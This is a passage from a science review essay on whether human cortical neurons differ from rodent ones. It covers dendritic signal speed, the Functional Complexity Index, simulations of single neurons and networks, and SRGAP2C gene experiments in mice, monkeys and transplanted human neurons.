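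### Differences that compensate for size

Some features of human neurons may compensate for the cells' larger size. For example, a signal takes longer to cross a larger neuron unless it travels faster. *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (Oláh, Lákovics et al., 2025) compared connected pairs of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of human and rat neocortex. The shortest route from one cell body to the other averaged 402 micrometres in humans and 260 in rats, but the signal took about 1.1 milliseconds in both.

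Axons carried signals at about 0.85 metres per second in both species. In human dendrites, however, signals imitating those from synapses travelled 26 per cent faster, and action potentials spreading back from the cell body travelled 47 per cent faster. Drugs that blocked several types of ion channel did not remove the difference. In the researchers' models, the main cause was the large number of dendrites around the base of the human cell, though thicker dendrites also contributed. The longer route and the higher speed may therefore both come from the neuron's size.

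On these figures, the higher speed in human dendrites seems to make up for only part of the extra distance. The dendritic part of the route was about 52 per cent longer in humans, so a signal travelling 26 per cent faster would still take about a fifth longer to cover it. The axonal part was also longer, with no gain in speed. The travel times came from 17 human and 19 rat pairs, enough to rule out a large difference but not one of 0.2 milliseconds. Human cells probably come close to the rat's timing but may not fully match it.

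A second case is the fast-spiking interneuron, a cell that inhibits other neurons quickly. Bakos, Tiszlavicz and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons*, recorded 91 of these cells from 65 patients and 94 from mice. Voltage at the cell body changed more slowly in the human cells, with a time constant of 6.7 milliseconds against 4.2 in mice, which should delay firing. But the human cells also fired at a lower threshold, −38.9 millivolts instead of −32.5, because the part of the axon where action potentials begin lacked certain potassium channels that hold firing back.

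A simple model shows how one change offsets the other. Suppose the cell starts at −70 millivolts and a steady input pushes it towards −20. With time constant τ, it reaches a threshold V after

t = τ × ln[50 / (−20 − V)].

A mouse cell takes 5.8 milliseconds to reach its threshold. A human cell would take 9.2 milliseconds with the mouse's threshold, but takes 6.5 with its own lower one, so the lower threshold removes most of the extra delay. Among the mouse neurons, slower cells also tended to have lower thresholds, which suggests that the same relationship holds in both species, with human cells at a different point along it.

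A feature that only restores the speed of a smaller brain doesn't explain why people think better than rats. The scaling view even depends on such features, because a brain could hardly grow a thousandfold if its neurons became slower and less reliable. The difference view needs features that let human cells do more than a rat's can. Two candidates are faster recovery of synapses and a calcium-based action potential that, according to Peng and Mittermaier, occurs in the dendrites of human upper-layer neurons but that nobody has observed in rodents. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) treated the first recordings from human dendrites as a sign of how species might differ, while noting that human dendrites, like rodent ones, are electrically excitable.

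The additional release sites are harder to explain as compensation for size, because human interneurons need less current to fire than mouse ones. Bakos and colleagues found that a steady current of 87 picoamperes was enough to make a human fast-spiking cell fire, while a mouse cell needed 248. Human pyramidal cells thus send a stronger signal to a cell that needs less. The currents are not directly comparable, since a synaptic current lasts only a millisecond or two and Molnár and colleagues used rats, but both differences make it easier for one pyramidal cell to trigger inhibition, which is more than compensation for size would require. The recordings do not show whether this improves thinking.

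### Patients, ages and areas

All the tissue these laboratories received came from people with a brain disease, so there is no healthy human tissue for comparison. Researchers can compare one disease with another. Kim and colleagues used tissue from 15 operations for epilepsy and 16 for tumours, and a feature present in both groups is unlikely to come from either disease. This comparison cannot exclude effects that patients might share, such as those of anaesthetics. Chameh, Rich and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons*, recorded only from tissue outside the diseased area but still could not exclude effects of illness or medication. Transport from the hospital seems to matter less, as Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found no change in the dendrites of rat tissue carried for 25 minutes in the same cooler.

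Age differences complicate some comparisons more than others. In Molnár and colleagues' study, the women averaged 53 years old and the men 43. About a third of the rat connections came from animals 18 to 28 days old, and the rest from animals about two months old. The human responses did not change with the patient's age, but this does not show what a middle-aged rat's synapses are like. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues used adult rats to avoid this problem. Bakos and colleagues found no relation between firing threshold and age in patients aged 11 to 85.

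The tissue also comes only from areas that surgeons remove, most often the temporal cortex, which has no exact counterpart in a rat. Brain areas differ so much that comparing mismatched ones can produce what looks like a difference between species. Within the human brain, about 1 per cent of possible connections between pyramidal cells exist in one part of the hippocampus, compared with 12 to 16 per cent in the cortex. The result from Bakos and colleagues is again more secure than most, because their thresholds were the same in frontal and temporal tissue.

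Slicing also damages the neurons. The main dendrite of a human layer 5 neuron can be 2 millimetres long, and the blade often cuts it. The sliced tissue no longer receives inputs from the rest of the brain or the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond during attention or sleep. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues thought that in an intact brain, these inputs and chemicals might make up for the weak signals from distant human dendrites.

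None of these studies recorded from an ape, and only the ten-species comparison included monkeys, so most of the other differences could be shared by other primates or by other animals with large brains. Harnett's group wanted to find out next whether primates more closely related to humans also have fewer ion channels than the rule predicts. If chimpanzees do, this exception to the rule is not unique to humans.

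## What simulations of single neurons show

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues could not tell whether the isolated dendrites of human layer 5 neurons process their inputs separately. A pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses, and researchers cannot switch them on and off one by one in a slice of tissue. They can do this easily in a computer model of the cell, where they can also give a human cell a rat's synapses, or remove one type of receptor, and see what changes.

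### How researchers build a model neuron

A detailed model starts from the shape of a real cell. While recording from a neuron, a researcher lets a marker spread into it from the pipette, then stains the slice and traces the branches in three dimensions under a microscope. Software divides the branches into short cylinders and calculates the voltage in each one from moment to moment:

capacitance × rate of change of voltage = current from neighbouring cylinders + current from synapses and ion channels − leak through the membrane.

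*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Wilfrid Rall, who showed that a dendrite behaves like a leaky electrical cable whose voltage varies along its length.

The electrical values come from measurements. In a typical model, each square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad and a resistance of 20,000 ohms. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 seconds, the time a patch of membrane takes to lose about 63 per cent of a sudden change in voltage. The modeller then adds sodium and potassium channels to the cell body and axon, and adjusts their density until the model fires as often as a real neuron given the same current. The modeller adds synapses last. The finished model should reproduce the measurements that went into it, but its response to thousands of inputs at once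 is a prediction that is hard to check in living tissue.

### Why NMDA receptors make a branch respond nonlinearly

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when transmitter arrives, whatever the voltage. NMDA receptors also need transmitter, but at the resting voltage magnesium ions block most of their pores. The block weakens as the voltage rises. Modellers usually describe it with a formula that Jahr and Stevens published in 1990, in which the unblocked share at voltage V (in millivolts) is

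B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γV) × [Mg]/3.57),

where [Mg] is the magnesium concentration in millimolar and γ sets how steeply the share rises with voltage.

With γ at 0.06 and a magnesium concentration of 1, the unblocked share of NMDA receptors is 5 per cent at −70 millivolts, 24 per cent at −40 and 52 per cent at −20. A single active synapse barely raises the voltage, so its NMDA receptors pass little current. When many neighbouring synapses are active together, they raise the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and raises the voltage further. This can produce an NMDA spike, a large response confined mainly to one branch. With γ at 0.08, the unblocked share rises from 1.3 per cent at −70 to 42 per cent at −20, a thirtyfold increase instead of a tenfold one. But the share is lower than with γ at 0.06 at every voltage below zero, so a steeper curve gives a stronger response only if there are enough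 receptors.

### A rat neuron and its artificial imitation

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a way to measure how complicated a neuron's responses are. They simulated the neuron, trained artificial neural networks to imitate it, and looked for the smallest network that succeeded. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), reprints the study as its first chapter.

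The neuron was a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex. The researchers simulated more than 200 hours of its activity, with random spikes arriving all over its dendrites. Each network received the same input spikes as the neuron and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. Only networks with five to eight layers met the researchers' standard of accuracy. One of these had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

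When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and raised the input rate to keep the neuron firing as often, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it. They also tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit could imitate that model, so the method does yield a small network when the neuron is simple.

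A smaller test showed what the extra units did. The researchers modelled nine synapses on one branch of a mouse neuron, and a network with four hidden units reproduced the branch's responses. One of the four units responded most when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. A branch with NMDA receptors can therefore distinguish the order of its inputs, which would be lost if the inputs were simply added together.

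The figure of five to eight layers is an upper limit, as Beniaguev acknowledges, because a smaller network might exist that the training did not find. He thought the limit might be fairly close to the true minimum. But *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a different kind of network, designed to resemble a neuron, that accurately imitated a detailed model of a neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. It used a few thousand adjustable numbers, while the earlier type of network had needed millions. The number of layers therefore depends partly on the type of network that Beniaguev, Segev and London chose.

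Their result is often quoted in discussions of the human brain, but the neuron was a rat's. It is good evidence that cortical neurons do much more than add up their inputs, but no evidence that human neurons are special. It also shows that an animal can have very complex neurons without human intelligence.

### The Functional Complexity Index

To compare species, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues from the same laboratory reversed the method. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, they used the same network for every neuron and measured how well it did on each. The work appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

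The researchers modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. For each species, three cells came from layers 2 and 3, and three each from layers 4, 5 and 6. They ran each model through 12,000 ten-second simulations, about 33 hours of simulated time, with random input spikes. They chose the input rates so that every cell fired about once a second, because differences in firing rate could have affected the scores. They trained a network with three layers of 128 units on 10,000 of the simulations, used another 1,000 to make choices about the training, and tested the result on the last 1,000.

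The network gives each millisecond a score for how likely a spike is. Researchers can set a threshold and count how many real spikes score above it and how many silent milliseconds do. Plotting one share against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures the network's accuracy. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike scores higher than a randomly chosen silent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The Functional Complexity Index is

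FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is log10(100), or 2. An AUC of 0.90 gives an index of log10(100)/2 = 1, an AUC of 0.99 gives log10(10)/2 = 0.5, and an AUC of 0.999 gives 0. The index rises as prediction gets worse, and doubling the error (1 − AUC) adds about 0.15.

The human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for the published paper, lists every cell's score. The two groups do not overlap, since the lowest human score was 0.315 and the highest rat score was 0.251.

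The human average is 70 per cent higher, but the scale is logarithmic, so this percentage has little meaning. The averages correspond to AUCs of 0.9942 for humans and 0.9972 for rats, which means the network imitated both species well but its error was about twice as large for the human cells. A cell that fires once a second has about 999 silent milliseconds for each spike. On average, the network gave about six of these a higher score than the spike in a human cell, and about three in a rat cell.

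The layers also ranked differently. These averages come from the scores in the data release:

| Layer | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |

In rats the highest scores were in layer 5, and in humans they were in layers 2 and 3, which also expanded most. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest that humans have more upper-layer neurons and that each is more complex.

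The reversal is less certain than the difference between species, because each average in the table comes from only three cells. The scores also depend on chance. The researchers trained the network three times on each cell, from different random starting points, and published the lowest index. For one rat cell, the three runs gave 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315. That spread is larger than the difference between the rat's layer 5 and its layers 2 and 3, though much smaller than the 0.156 gap between species.

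### Larger dendrites and stronger synapses

All 24 models had the same membrane capacitance and resistance, so the gap between the species had to come mainly from the cells' shapes and synapses. Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features of shape. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, accounting for 74 per cent of its variation. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 per cent. The number of such branches alone accounted for only 29 per cent.

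They also report that 23 features together explain all the variation. This would be true of almost any 23 features, because a formula with 23 features and a constant has 24 adjustable numbers, enough to fit 24 cells exactly. The figure for the best pair is also somewhat inflated, because that pair was chosen from 1,653. The result for area alone is more convincing.

Area may partly be a proxy for the number of inputs. The models place one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite in both species, so a cell with twice as much dendrite gets twice as many synapses. But in the wiring maps of Loomba and colleagues, human dendrites had fewer synapses per micrometre than mouse dendrites (0.88 against 2.15, according to Kanari and colleagues). If rats resemble mice in this, the models overestimate how many more inputs a human cell has. Repeating the simulations with measured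 densities would show how much of the gap depends on the assumed density.

To separate the effect of shape from that of synapses, the researchers gave rat synapses to all 24 cells. The human average fell from 0.38 to about 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the rat cells. Shape alone produces about a quarter of the gap, and the rest appears when the human cells get human synapses.

The human synapses had larger conductances than the rat ones, so each passed more current, and a steeper NMDA curve (a higher γ). Aizenbud and colleagues tested both kinds of synapse on a single branch of a human cell. The response jumped once about 35 human synapses were active together, whereas with rat synapses it rose in proportion to the number active, up to about 50. Giving cells only the larger conductances or only the steeper curve raised the index just slightly above its value with rat synapses, so most of the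 effect required both. The larger conductances alone were enough to produce an NMDA spike in the single-branch test, so being able to produce one does not guarantee a high index.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether human synapses have these properties. The values come from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), which modelled six human cells from layers 2 and 3. Its models, fitted to recordings, gave an estimated NMDA conductance of 1.31 nanosiemens per contact, with a steep dependence on voltage. Aizenbud and colleagues used these estimates for human cells in every layer.

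Recordings by another group suggest the opposite. In *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) released the transmitter glutamate onto dendrites and also stimulated nearby synapses. Human neurons could produce NMDA spikes, but less readily than rodent neurons. In their simulations, this was because human dendrites are wider, so the same current raises the voltage less. Both groups could be partly right, since a human synapse might be stronger but still less able to trigger a spike in a wide branch. Kanari and colleagues found that human dendrites are almost twice as thick as a mouse's near the cell body but about equally thick beyond 150 micrometres, so the answer may depend on where along the dendrite the synapses are. If human NMDA spikes are harder to trigger in general, the models exaggerate the property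 that most raises human cells' scores.

### From "hard to predict" to "computes more"

In a Hebrew University announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Steigman (2026) describes human neurons as capable of "significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals". The study measured how hard it was for one network to predict the cells, and rats were the only other mammals included.

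Something can be hard to predict without computing anything useful, as with the motion of a double pendulum. The simulated neurons are not random, so noise does not explain their scores. But a neuron whose spikes depended on tiny details of its input would score high even if those details meant nothing to the animal. The index also can't distinguish a neuron the network can't imitate from one it learns slowly. In one run on a rat layer 4 cell, the index was 0.256 within the published limit of 500,000 training steps and 0.228 at a check just after it. More training would probably lower the scores of both species, so it is unlikely to remove the gap, but a cell with more inputs also gives the network more to learn.

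Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the network. A network that is too powerful would predict every cell well, and one that is too weak would make even simple cells look complex. They repeated the test on some cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks, and the ranking stayed nearly the same. Shapira and colleagues found that a human cell was harder to predict than a rat cell at every depth they tried. This is good evidence that the gap does not come from the choice of three layers. But all these networks are of one type, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* shows that the same neuron can be far easier to predict with another type. An index based on that network might give a smaller gap or rank the cells differently.

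Using random inputs is another limitation, because inputs in a living brain arrive in patterns, and learning may place related synapses close together. Beniaguev reports that the seven-layer network, trained only on random inputs, also predicted the rat neuron's response to clustered and synchronised ones, so it had learned something general about the neuron. But nobody knows whether natural inputs would make the difference between human and rat cells larger or smaller.

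The models also lack the ion channels that let dendrites produce sodium and calcium spikes, because few models of such channels have been checked against experiments. This omission could most affect the comparison between layers. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found larger dendritic spikes in rat layer 5 cells than in human ones, so adding the channels might raise the rat's layer 5 scores more. Human upper-layer cells have an unusual calcium spike, which might raise their scores too.

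*The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers hope to test other species, including non-human primates. Their results suggest that if dendritic area is the best predictor of the index, other animals with large pyramidal cells should also score highly. Mahon noted that dendrites grow in most large-brained species. The high human score would then be largely an effect of size. Synapses could still set humans apart, but only if those of macaques or chimpanzees are more like a rat's than a human's.

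### Abilities that models can demonstrate

A more direct way to study what a neuron computes is to look for a particular task it can do. One such task is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output is on only when exactly one of two inputs is active. A neuron that only adds excitatory inputs cannot do this, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together must reach it as well. Shapira and colleagues describe recordings and models of human upper-layer neurons in which a dendrite's calcium spike appears in response to either input alone but not to both together, so a single dendrite can perform something like XOR.

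This is a clearer result than a complexity score, but a few simple units connected in two layers can also compute XOR. It is also not certain that human neurons are the only ones that can compute it. Beniaguev describes a first attempt to find synapse positions that would make a model of an ordinary cortical neuron compute XOR.

Simulations can also be used to count how many parts of a dendrite can act independently. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues review, a human upper-layer cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Independent parts let a cell distinguish more arrangements of its inputs. Suppose a cell receives four contacts from a pool of four axons, and an axon can make more than one contact. If the cell simply adds its inputs, only the number of contacts from each axon matters, and there are 35 possible combinations. If the cell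 has two identical branches that each respond nonlinearly to a pair of contacts, it also matters which contacts share a branch. Each branch can receive 10 possible pairs, so there are 55 ways to fill the two. In principle, a cell with 25 independent parts can therefore store more than a cell with 14, but whether the brain uses that capacity depends on learning being able to put the right synapses on the right branches.

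Measurements show that human upper-layer neurons can follow changes in their input at up to about 400 to 600 cycles per second, compared with 100 to 200 for a rat's. In models reviewed by Shapira and colleagues, this difference comes from the cell's size. A large dendritic tree draws current away from the start of the axon, which makes action potentials begin more abruptly and lets the cell time them more precisely. Because the larger neuron is faster than the smaller one, rather than just as fast, this supports the difference view better than most effects of size do, although the difference is still one of degree.

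### Networks inferred from the shapes of neurons

Kanari and colleagues studied how larger dendrites affect a whole network. They filled a virtual block of layers 2 and 3 with copies of traced neurons, using about 15,000 cells for humans and 17,000 for mice. They counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within 2 micrometres of a dendrite. They then deleted connections at random until about 4 per cent of neuron pairs in each species remained connected.

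They measured the complexity of the networks by counting directed simplices, which are groups of neurons that can be ordered so that each one sends a connection to all those after it. A group of n neurons needs n(n − 1)/2 connections. The largest groups of pyramidal cells had 13 neurons in the human network and 10 in the mouse network, which require 78 and 45 connections. The human network also had about three times as many groups overall, although each human pyramidal cell received fewer connections on average (538, against 712 in the mouse network).

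If connections formed at random at this rate, even a group of 10 would practically never occur in a network of this size. The groups arise because an axon that passes near one cell is likely to pass near its neighbours too. To find out whether shape or spacing caused the difference between species, Kanari and colleagues built a hybrid network with human spacing, human axons and mouse dendrites enlarged to the human length. Its pyramidal cells formed groups much like those in the mouse network. This is good evidence that, in the model, the dense branching near the human cell body produces the larger groups. Among interneurons, whose branching differs less between the species, the number of cells mattered more.

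But closeness between two branches doesn't establish that they form a synapse. The gap at a real synapse is about 0.02 micrometres. A spine can bridge the rest of a 2-micrometre distance, but many axons pass within reach of a dendrite without connecting to it. Kanari and colleagues say that their random deletion rules out a direct comparison with real circuits. They also think they may have undercounted the human groups, because surgery and slicing cut off much of each human axon.

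Measured wiring gives further reasons for caution. Real synapses are not a random selection from the possible ones, since axons in the fragment that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped connected preferentially to certain partners. The figure of 4 per cent is also uncertain. Kanari and colleagues divided 15,000 synapses per human neuron by four synapses per connection, and 12,000 per mouse neuron by 3.2, which gives 3,750 partners in both species, or 3.75 per cent of a network of 100,000 cells. In the mapped fragment, however, nearly all connections had just one synapse. Cut axons and distant inputs may explain some of the discrepancy, but with one synapse per connection the figure would be 15 per cent for humans and 12 per cent for mice.

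One measured result does fit the model. Peng and colleagues found few loops among human upper-layer pyramidal cells, as expected if signals mostly pass through groups in one direction. But they recorded from at most ten or so cells at a time, too few to find a group of 13. *Uncovering the Basis of Human Connectome Complexity*, a 2026 conference abstract, also reports that wiring predicted from human cell shapes forms more complex networks. The predictions matched observed wiring best with an added rule compatible with Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. A neuron's shape thus limits which partners it can have, and experience probably helps to select among them.

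## What genes, cell types and transplant experiments show

Human and mouse tissue differ in thousands of ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference produces which ability. Researchers can isolate one difference in a simulation, for example by giving a human neuron a rat's synapses and changing nothing else, but the result depends on how good the model is. Genetic engineering lets them isolate one in a living animal. If they add one human gene to some mice but not to their littermates, the gene is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so it is the cause of any difference in wiring or learning larger than chance would produce.

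Putting a human gene into a mouse shows what the gene can do there, but it may act differently in a person. Researchers can also remove the gene from human neurons to test whether the neurons need it to develop normally. They have done both experiments with SRGAP2C, a gene that only humans have.

### Sorting cells by their active genes

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes but uses only some of them. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so anatomists can sort cells into types by counting each gene's RNA molecules. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* did this with MERFISH, a method that leaves the tissue intact. Fluorescent probes light up the RNA over many rounds of imaging, in a sequence of light and dark that identifies the gene. The researchers counted the RNA of 4,000 genes in slices of temporal cortex from four men. Software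 grouped cells with similar counts into 125 populations: 29 of excitatory neurons, 39 of interneurons and 57 of other cells.

The number of populations depends partly on how finely the software divides the cells, so broad types give a more reliable comparison between species. The broad types of neuron in the human samples also occur in mouse cortex, mostly in the same layers but in different proportions. Some excitatory neurons send their axons mainly to other parts of the cortex, while others send them to deeper structures. The first group made up 93 per cent of excitatory neurons in the human samples (about 13 for each neuron in the second group) and 71 per cent in mice (between two and three for each).

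In humans, a smaller share of interneurons contained the protein parvalbumin, and a larger share were VIP cells, which often inhibit other interneurons. This agrees with the expanded interneuron network that Loomba and colleagues found by tracing connections.

In the human samples but not in the mouse samples, the cell bodies of neurons also lay next to oligodendrocytes, which insulate axons, and microglia, the brain's immune cells, more often than expected by chance. The researchers suggested that the nearby oligodendrocytes help to feed human neurons, which may use more energy each time they fire than mouse neurons do, but they did not test this. Several mouse brain areas had similar mixtures of cells, so the choice of area probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the species.

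Libé-Philippot (2025), in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, also concluded that humans share most types of cortical neuron with other mammals, but added that sorting cells by RNA can miss differences within a type. For example, the protein LRRC37B sits at the start of the axon, where action potentials begin, in some human pyramidal cells but not in others of the same type. Chimpanzees have the gene too, but researchers have not detected the protein at that spot in their pyramidal cells. Mouse neurons became harder to excite when researchers made them produce it. LRRC37B may therefore be a difference between humans and chimpanzees that a list of cell types would not include, although nobody has yet shown how it affects a whole circuit.

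### How SRGAP2C slows synapses and adds to them

All mammals have the gene SRGAP2A, whose protein helps synapses to mature. Duplications in our ancestors left incomplete copies of it in the genome. According to *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*, two of these copies contain only the first 9 of the original gene's 22 coding segments. SRGAP2C, the better studied of the two, appeared 2 to 3 million years ago, before most of the growth in human brain size.

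The incomplete copy of the gene can partly switch off the complete one because its shortened protein can still pair with the full-length protein. The shortened protein is unstable, and the cell destroys its full-length partner along with it. If a neuron had equal amounts of the two proteins and they paired at random, half of the full-length molecules would have a shortened partner. With twice as much of the shortened protein, two-thirds would.

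When researchers make mouse pyramidal cells produce SRGAP2C, the cells' synapses mature more slowly and become more numerous, both excitatory and inhibitory. Reducing SRGAP2A directly has much the same effect. So although SRGAP2C is a new gene, it changes synapses in degree, and a mouse could also get there by making less of a protein it already has.

Other gene duplicates found only in humans affect the number of neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes two, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, that keep the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer. The human genome therefore contains new genes that fit the scaling view, as well as genes that alter synapses.

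### Mice with the human gene

Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, wanted to know where the additional synapses come from and whether they affect behaviour. They bred mice in which they could switch on SRGAP2C in chosen cells, and traced the inputs to those cells with a modified rabies virus:

1. In mouse embryos, they used electric pulses to get DNA into a few cells that would become layer 2 and 3 neurons in the touch area of the cortex. The DNA switched on SRGAP2C. It also gave the cells a receptor that lets the virus in and a coat protein that the virus needs in order to spread.
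2. When the mice were adults, the researchers injected a virus that lacked its own coat protein. It could infect only the prepared cells and spread from them to the neurons that send them signals. It stopped there because those neurons could not supply the coat protein.
3. After a week, they counted the infected neurons throughout the brain and divided by the number of prepared cells.

The controls were littermates that received the same DNA and virus but had no SRGAP2C to switch on. In the seven mice with the gene, each prepared cell received signals from more cortical neurons than in the ten controls. The additional inputs came from nearby excitatory cells, especially in layer 4, from a motor area, and from the touch area on the opposite side of the brain. The number of inputs from beneath the cortex did not differ between the groups. The number of interneurons sending signals to each cell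 did not differ either, so if the cells with SRGAP2C also had more inhibitory synapses, as in earlier work, each interneuron must have made more of them.

For the remaining tests, the team bred mice with SRGAP2C in all their cortical pyramidal cells. They first recorded neurons while a vibrating bar moved the animals' whiskers. About 34 per cent of neurons became more active in mice with the gene, compared with 23 per cent in ordinary mice. The neurons were also quieter between stimuli, so their activity was a more reliable sign of whether something was touching the whiskers. In a computer model, strengthening the connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 was enough to reproduce some of these changes. The recordings covered more than 1,500 neurons but came from only four ordinary mice and three with the gene, so the evidence is weaker than the number of neurons suggests.

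In the learning test, mice used their whiskers to feel one of two rough surfaces, with grooves 0.2 or 2 millimetres apart, and licked a left or right spout to indicate which. They had one session a day for 50 days and counted as having learned the task if they reached 75 per cent correct. About 60 per cent of the 20 ordinary mice learned it, compared with about 90 per cent of the 18 mice with SRGAP2C. The two groups had similar numbers of sessions and trials and drank similar amounts of water, so neither practice nor thirst explains the difference.

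The advantage appeared in two separate batches of mice, which makes it more credible. But it was only narrowly significant, with a reported p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the gene had no effect) of 0.043. A 90 per cent success rate among 18 mice means about 16 succeeded, and if one of those had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.11.

Better touch may not fully explain the improvement. In a training stage before the main test, the correct side alternated, so the mice could succeed by remembering where the last reward had been. Mice with SRGAP2C needed fewer sessions for this stage too. The gene was also active in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotional learning, so the improvement may not have come from the cortex alone.

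The researchers switched the gene on only in cells that had already finished dividing, so the experiment is evidence that a change in synapses can improve learning without additional neurons. This counts against an extreme version of the scaling view, in which only the number of neurons matters. The experiment is much weaker evidence that such changes explain human thought. More than half of the ordinary mice learned the same task, so the gene made success more likely but did not give the mice a new ability. A defender of the scaling view can accept that SRGAP2C adjusts how many connections a neuron has and still attribute most of the gap between mice and people to the number of neurons.

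It is also uncertain how closely these mice resemble humans. Schmidt and colleagues describe the higher density of synapses as a human feature, and in their mice SRGAP2C increased the density of spines on some dendrites. But Loomba and colleagues found fewer spines per length of dendrite in humans than in mice. Both could be right if human dendrites would have even fewer spines without the gene. In that case, mice with SRGAP2C have one of the changes that occurred in humans but not the others that came with it, so their wiring is not human-like.

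### Monkeys with the human gene

A macaque is a closer match to a human. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (2023), Meng, Lin and colleagues used a virus to insert SRGAP2C into macaque eggs, and eight monkeys with the gene were born. Scans showed that the brains of four of them developed more slowly than those of four ordinary monkeys. The monkeys with the gene had smaller brains at three months, and their brains were still growing at three years, after those of the ordinary monkeys had peaked in size. They also weighed less as infants, which may account for some of the early difference in brain size.

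Meng and colleagues compared the spines of two monkeys from each group at the age of two. In the touch area, the monkeys with the gene had more thin spines, which are typical of immature synapses. In the prefrontal cortex, total spine density was about the same in both groups, but the monkeys with the gene had fewer spines of a mature, stubby type. As in mice, the gene seemed to slow the maturing of synapses and, in the touch area, to increase their number.

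The behavioural tests mostly measured skill with the hands. In one, monkeys picked food out of five holes of different widths. At three to four years old, the four monkeys with SRGAP2C took longer than the four ordinary ones, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. In another test, the food was behind a transparent barrier, and monkeys with the gene were less likely to hit the barrier by reaching straight for the food.

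A slower start and better later performance would be expected if longer development improves the final result, but eight monkeys are too few to establish that it does. They can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways. Even if every monkey with the gene had beaten every ordinary one, a separation that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared many measures of the brain and of behaviour, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ this much by chance.

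### Removing the genes from human neurons

Human neurons mature slowly even in a mouse's brain. According to Libé-Philippot, when researchers grow neurons from human, chimpanzee and mouse stem cells and transplant them into mouse cortex, each neuron matures at the pace of its own species. Much of the timing must therefore be set inside the cell, not by the surrounding brain or the animal's experience.

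To test whether human neurons need SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C for this slow pace, Libé-Philippot and his colleagues in Pierre Vanderhaeghen's laboratory in Leuven switched off both genes in human neurons, transplanted the neurons into mice and followed them for 18 months. By then the synapses were comparable to those of children aged five to ten, according to flanders.bio's announcement of the study, *Scientists discover unexpected link between genes involved in human brain evolution*. That is roughly three to seven times as fast as in a child, although comparing transplanted neurons with a child's brain is not ideal.

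*Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons* (2024) also identified how the genes slow the growth of synapses. The protein SYNGAP1 slows this growth. SYNGAP1 and SRGAP2A each reduce the amount of the other at the synapse, and in most mammals the two are roughly in balance. In humans, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C lower the level of SRGAP2A, so SYNGAP1 builds up and synapses grow more slowly.

Neurons with too little SYNGAP1 provide a test of this account. People with only one working copy of the SYNGAP1 gene often have intellectual disability or autism. In human neurons with the same defect, SRGAP2A builds up and synapses mature early. When the researchers also reduced SRGAP2A in such neurons, SYNGAP1 returned to the synapses and they no longer matured early, as the account predicts.

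Early synapses also lead to early activity. Vermaercke, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *SYNGAP1 deficiency disrupts synaptic neoteny in xenotransplanted human cortical neurons in vivo*, studied human neurons that lacked SYNGAP1 and were transplanted into mice. Barker (2025), in *Protein tug-of-war controls pace of synaptic development, sets human brains apart*, reports that these neurons began responding to the mouse's visual input three months before unaltered human neurons did. Vanderhaeghen told Barker that researchers had expected the circuit to compensate and keep to its normal timetable.

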